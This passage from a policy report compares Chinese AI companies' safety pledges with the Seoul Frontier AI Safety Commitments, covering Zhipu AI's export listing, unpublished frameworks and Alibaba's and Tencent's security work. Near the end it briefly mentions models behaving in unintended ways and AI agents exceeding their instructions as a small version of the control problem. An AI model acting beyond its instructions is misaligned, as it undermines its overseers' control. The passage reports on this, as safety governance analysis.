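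The six-point initiative that CnAISDA presented in Paris was more ambitious. It called for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for companies, researchers and governments to share safety information. Its English text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. That sounds close to the Seoul Commitments, but the Chinese text is weaker, calling for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. Both texts are proposals for international co-operation, and no company signed them.

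### The American listing of Zhipu AI

The United States added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, an export blacklist of organisations it considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy, less than four weeks before the Paris summit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the decision on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), and it took effect the next day.

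The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), covers Zhipu AI and nine related companies on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Anyone supplying them with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* says the company also received a special designation extending the controls to some foreign-made products, but Zhipu's entry in the rule shows none.

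Zhipu AI replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology. It also promised to stay active in AI internationally while "adhering to the highest safety standards".

None of the sources found links the listing to Zhipu AI's part in the summits. The American explanation is about military research. Geopolitechs notes that the company had signed the Seoul Commitments, but doesn't suggest a connection with the listing. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) comes closest, predicting that the listing would probably affect business confidence and international co-operation.

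That prediction is plausible, but the listing didn't stop Zhipu AI from taking part in a summit. Export controls restrict what others may supply to a company, so it can still sign a voluntary pledge or send someone to France. The listing is more likely to affect technical work with American organisations, whose lawyers would want to check what they could share. CnAISDA has a similar problem because one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on the Entity List. Singer and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for Americans to work with the network's members.

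### New Delhi

India co-hosted the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi a year later. The companies involved had changed from one summit to the next, so evidence from Paris can't establish which Chinese companies took part in New Delhi. That would require evidence from the New Delhi summit, such as the organisers' records of delegates, speakers and exhibitors, and the signatories of any company pledge made there.

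## Have the Chinese companies done what they promised?

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments is known to have published the safety framework it promised, as of June 2026 for Zhipu AI and December 2025 for MiniMax and 01.AI. Chinese companies have done more to fulfil a separate pledge they made in China in December 2024, but that pledge requires less, and the only evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves.

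### The missing frameworks

Signatories of the Seoul Commitments were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR's undated tracking page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had not published a frontier AI safety policy. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, which METR doesn't count among the 12.

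Five of the 17 non-Chinese signatories also fell short. Three Chinese companies are too few to show a national pattern, and MiniMax and 01.AI could fairly say that they signed only three days before the summit. But Nvidia joined at the same time and had a framework by December.

Publishing a framework is also a fairly low bar. METR found that only nine of the 12 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and only eight gave conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 and found that a company copying every best practice among them would get 54%, three times the median. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. The Western record is therefore a poor standard of good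 behaviour, but outsiders can at least read those frameworks and notice when they change.

### What Zhipu AI has disclosed

The best recent evidence on Zhipu AI comes from the same index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One reviewer was Zeng Yi, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park. Zhipu AI answered the institute's survey and chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" as the status of its framework. The institute also drew on model cards and research papers. It doesn't mention stock-market filings, but a framework published in one would seem to contradict the company's own answer.

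Zhipu AI did report some safety work. Its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. The company also reported that it has a written emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, held a drill in the past year, and can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

These measures are useful if Zhipu AI described them accurately, and the institute gave the company some credit for them. But they don't meet the Seoul Commitments, because the company still hadn't published thresholds for severe risks.

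The company has given reasons for withholding a related document, its plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. In 2026 it said the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. Neither reason would excuse the missing framework, because the Commitments cover frontier models whether or not they amount to general intelligence, and companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why.

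The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reported that Zhipu AI was developing a plan for existential risk. But the company still received an F for existential safety in the next edition, as did five of the other eight developers.

Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. He was the only chief executive of the nine graded companies to sign. His signature suggests real concern, which makes the company's lack of a framework harder to explain.

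There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI because the institute doesn't grade them. Either company may have published something in 2026, after METR's December count.

### China's own pledge

All three companies had already signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT drafted and released through an industry alliance in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 signatories by their legal names, so MiniMax appears as "Shanghai Xiyu". Other signatories include Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime, China Mobile and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

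The two pledges overlap on organisation, testing and transparency, but differ on what happens when a model is too dangerous:

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Internal organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up a specialised team |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; red-team for severe and novel threats | Red-team before every release or update; for large models, give priority to general abilities and to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
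| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| When a model crosses a limit | Follow a set process; do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | No specific promise |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France; report models' abilities and limits | Disclose safety measures, and models' abilities, limits and risks; no set document or deadline |
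| Outside involvement | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess risks | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Data | No separate promise on training or user data | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased models against theft and insiders | Run regular penetration tests and prepare for security incidents |
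| Open models | No separate promise | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese pledge is more practical than the Seoul text for ordinary security. It also has a line on open models, for which the Seoul text has no specific rule. That line is useful because Chinese developers release many of their models openly, but it doesn't specify which measures are appropriate.

The most important difference is between a "baseline" and a threshold. A company could set a baseline for severe risks and refuse to release any model that failed it. It could also choose a minimum score on a test for offensive content, release a model that fell short, and still claim to have kept its word. The Seoul text also lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it ties them to severe risks and to a decision about whether to go ahead.

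The testing clauses differ in emphasis in a similar way. The Chinese pledge gives priority to tests of reliability, such as whether a hospital can rely on a model's medical answers. These tests reveal little about whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The July 2025 version and the companies' disclosures

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented an expanded text, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment on international co-operation, which covers public education, skills training and sharing experience of risks. The sixth commitment now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing its abuse in high-risk situations.

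This brought the pledge somewhat closer to the concerns behind the Seoul Commitments, but it still contains no threshold or promise to stop. In the 2024 text, the companies had promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The revised commitment no longer mentions either, and it deals with misuse by people rather than loss of control.

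It is unclear whether any company has signed the new version. According to the published text, CnAISDA's members launched it, but the text lists no company signatories. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commented below the article that this was misleading. The reader said that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had disclosed its work on the first pledge that same month.

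The commenter is probably right about the signatures. CAICT's 2026 report counts the signatories of the original pledge but not those of the new one. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba under a framework last updated in July 2025 but dates their pledge to 2024, so it seems to have treated the two texts as one. DeepSeek's absence from the second round is therefore only weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

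According to CAICT, 18 of the companies disclosed in July 2025 what they had done about the original pledge. CAICT's disclosure website presents 43 examples, whose topics include the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. That is an average of between two and three examples per company for a pledge with six parts, though CAICT may have published only a selection.

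This was more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get, and it came within eight months. But CAICT's account doesn't describe any independent check. When it presented the new text, CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify their practices. In its report six months later, it still described such testing as something industry could do in future, partly to ensure that the disclosures were true. CAICT also isn't independent, since it drafted the pledge and thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in the report for their help.

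### What Alibaba and Tencent publish

Alibaba had not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also did not answer the institute's survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. The institute's reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment, but credited it with having one safety team for the Qwen models and another for the whole company. They also thought it was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

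Alibaba's most substantial recent publication on safety is a white paper written with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its title means roughly "Discipline Oneself, Benefit Others: Responsible Technology in the Intelligent Age". Li Wenyao (2026) reported on the *Global Times* group's website around 1 April that this was the fourth year in a row Alibaba had published work on AI governance.

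The white paper is mainly about the security of AI agents. Zhang Rong, who heads safety at Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory, said the risks were most concentrated where agents use software tools and run code. Alibaba therefore trained Qwen to write safer code, using material drawn from tens of millions of real software vulnerabilities, and put several layers of controls around the model. Zhang compared building one's own agent to leaving a safe outside the front door, and recommended finished products such as Qoder and MuleRun instead.

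This is serious engineering, though some of the presentation sounds like advertising. Insecure code can do a lot of damage, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a small version of the control problem that worries safety researchers. But Li's report includes no thresholds for severe risks and no circumstances in which Alibaba would withhold a model.

There is less evidence on Tencent. The institute doesn't grade it, and METR's page doesn't list it among the companies with frameworks. CAICT reports that Tencent has an internal body for AI safety governance and that its Zhuque laboratory built AI Infra Guard, a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses. Tencent also monitors vulnerabilities using an inventory of the components in its AI systems. These measures fit the infrastructure clause of the Chinese pledge well, but they don't address what Tencent would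 do if one of its own models could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

### Whether the Chinese pledge shows convergence

Singer argued for convergence in January 2025, saying that the two pledges have so much in common, including some identical wording, that the Seoul pledge probably inspired the Chinese one. He also thought the industry ministry's backing gave the Chinese pledge particular weight. The alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 had already formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, the companies' vague promises could become legal duties in a few years.

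Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in time for Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. MiniMax and 01.AI signed within two weeks, but the frameworks did not follow. Singer was more cautious by October, when he, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest noted in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. They called compliance a key indicator of how much Chinese developers cared about safety.

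The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher. One dismissed the pledges signed by companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute attributed the grades of Alibaba, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own initiative on safety. It said that leaving existential risk entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". The companies do answer to binding rules at home, but the reporting rules that the institute cites deal mainly with illegal or harmful content, and it notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

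Chinese companies have described real teams, tests and security tools, so "largely symbolic" is too strong for their pledge as a whole. But it fairly describes the pledge's effect on severe risks so far. For example, when CAICT advises companies in its own report to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, it uses OpenAI's framework as the example. Its example from Alibaba, a few lines earlier, is about compliance on personal data, content, model security and intellectual property.

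The strongest evidence of convergence on severe risks comes from a research institution. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Alibaba's partner on its white paper had therefore already written the kind of document that Alibaba lacks. METR also offers sample frameworks, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, so Chinese companies could build on existing documents.
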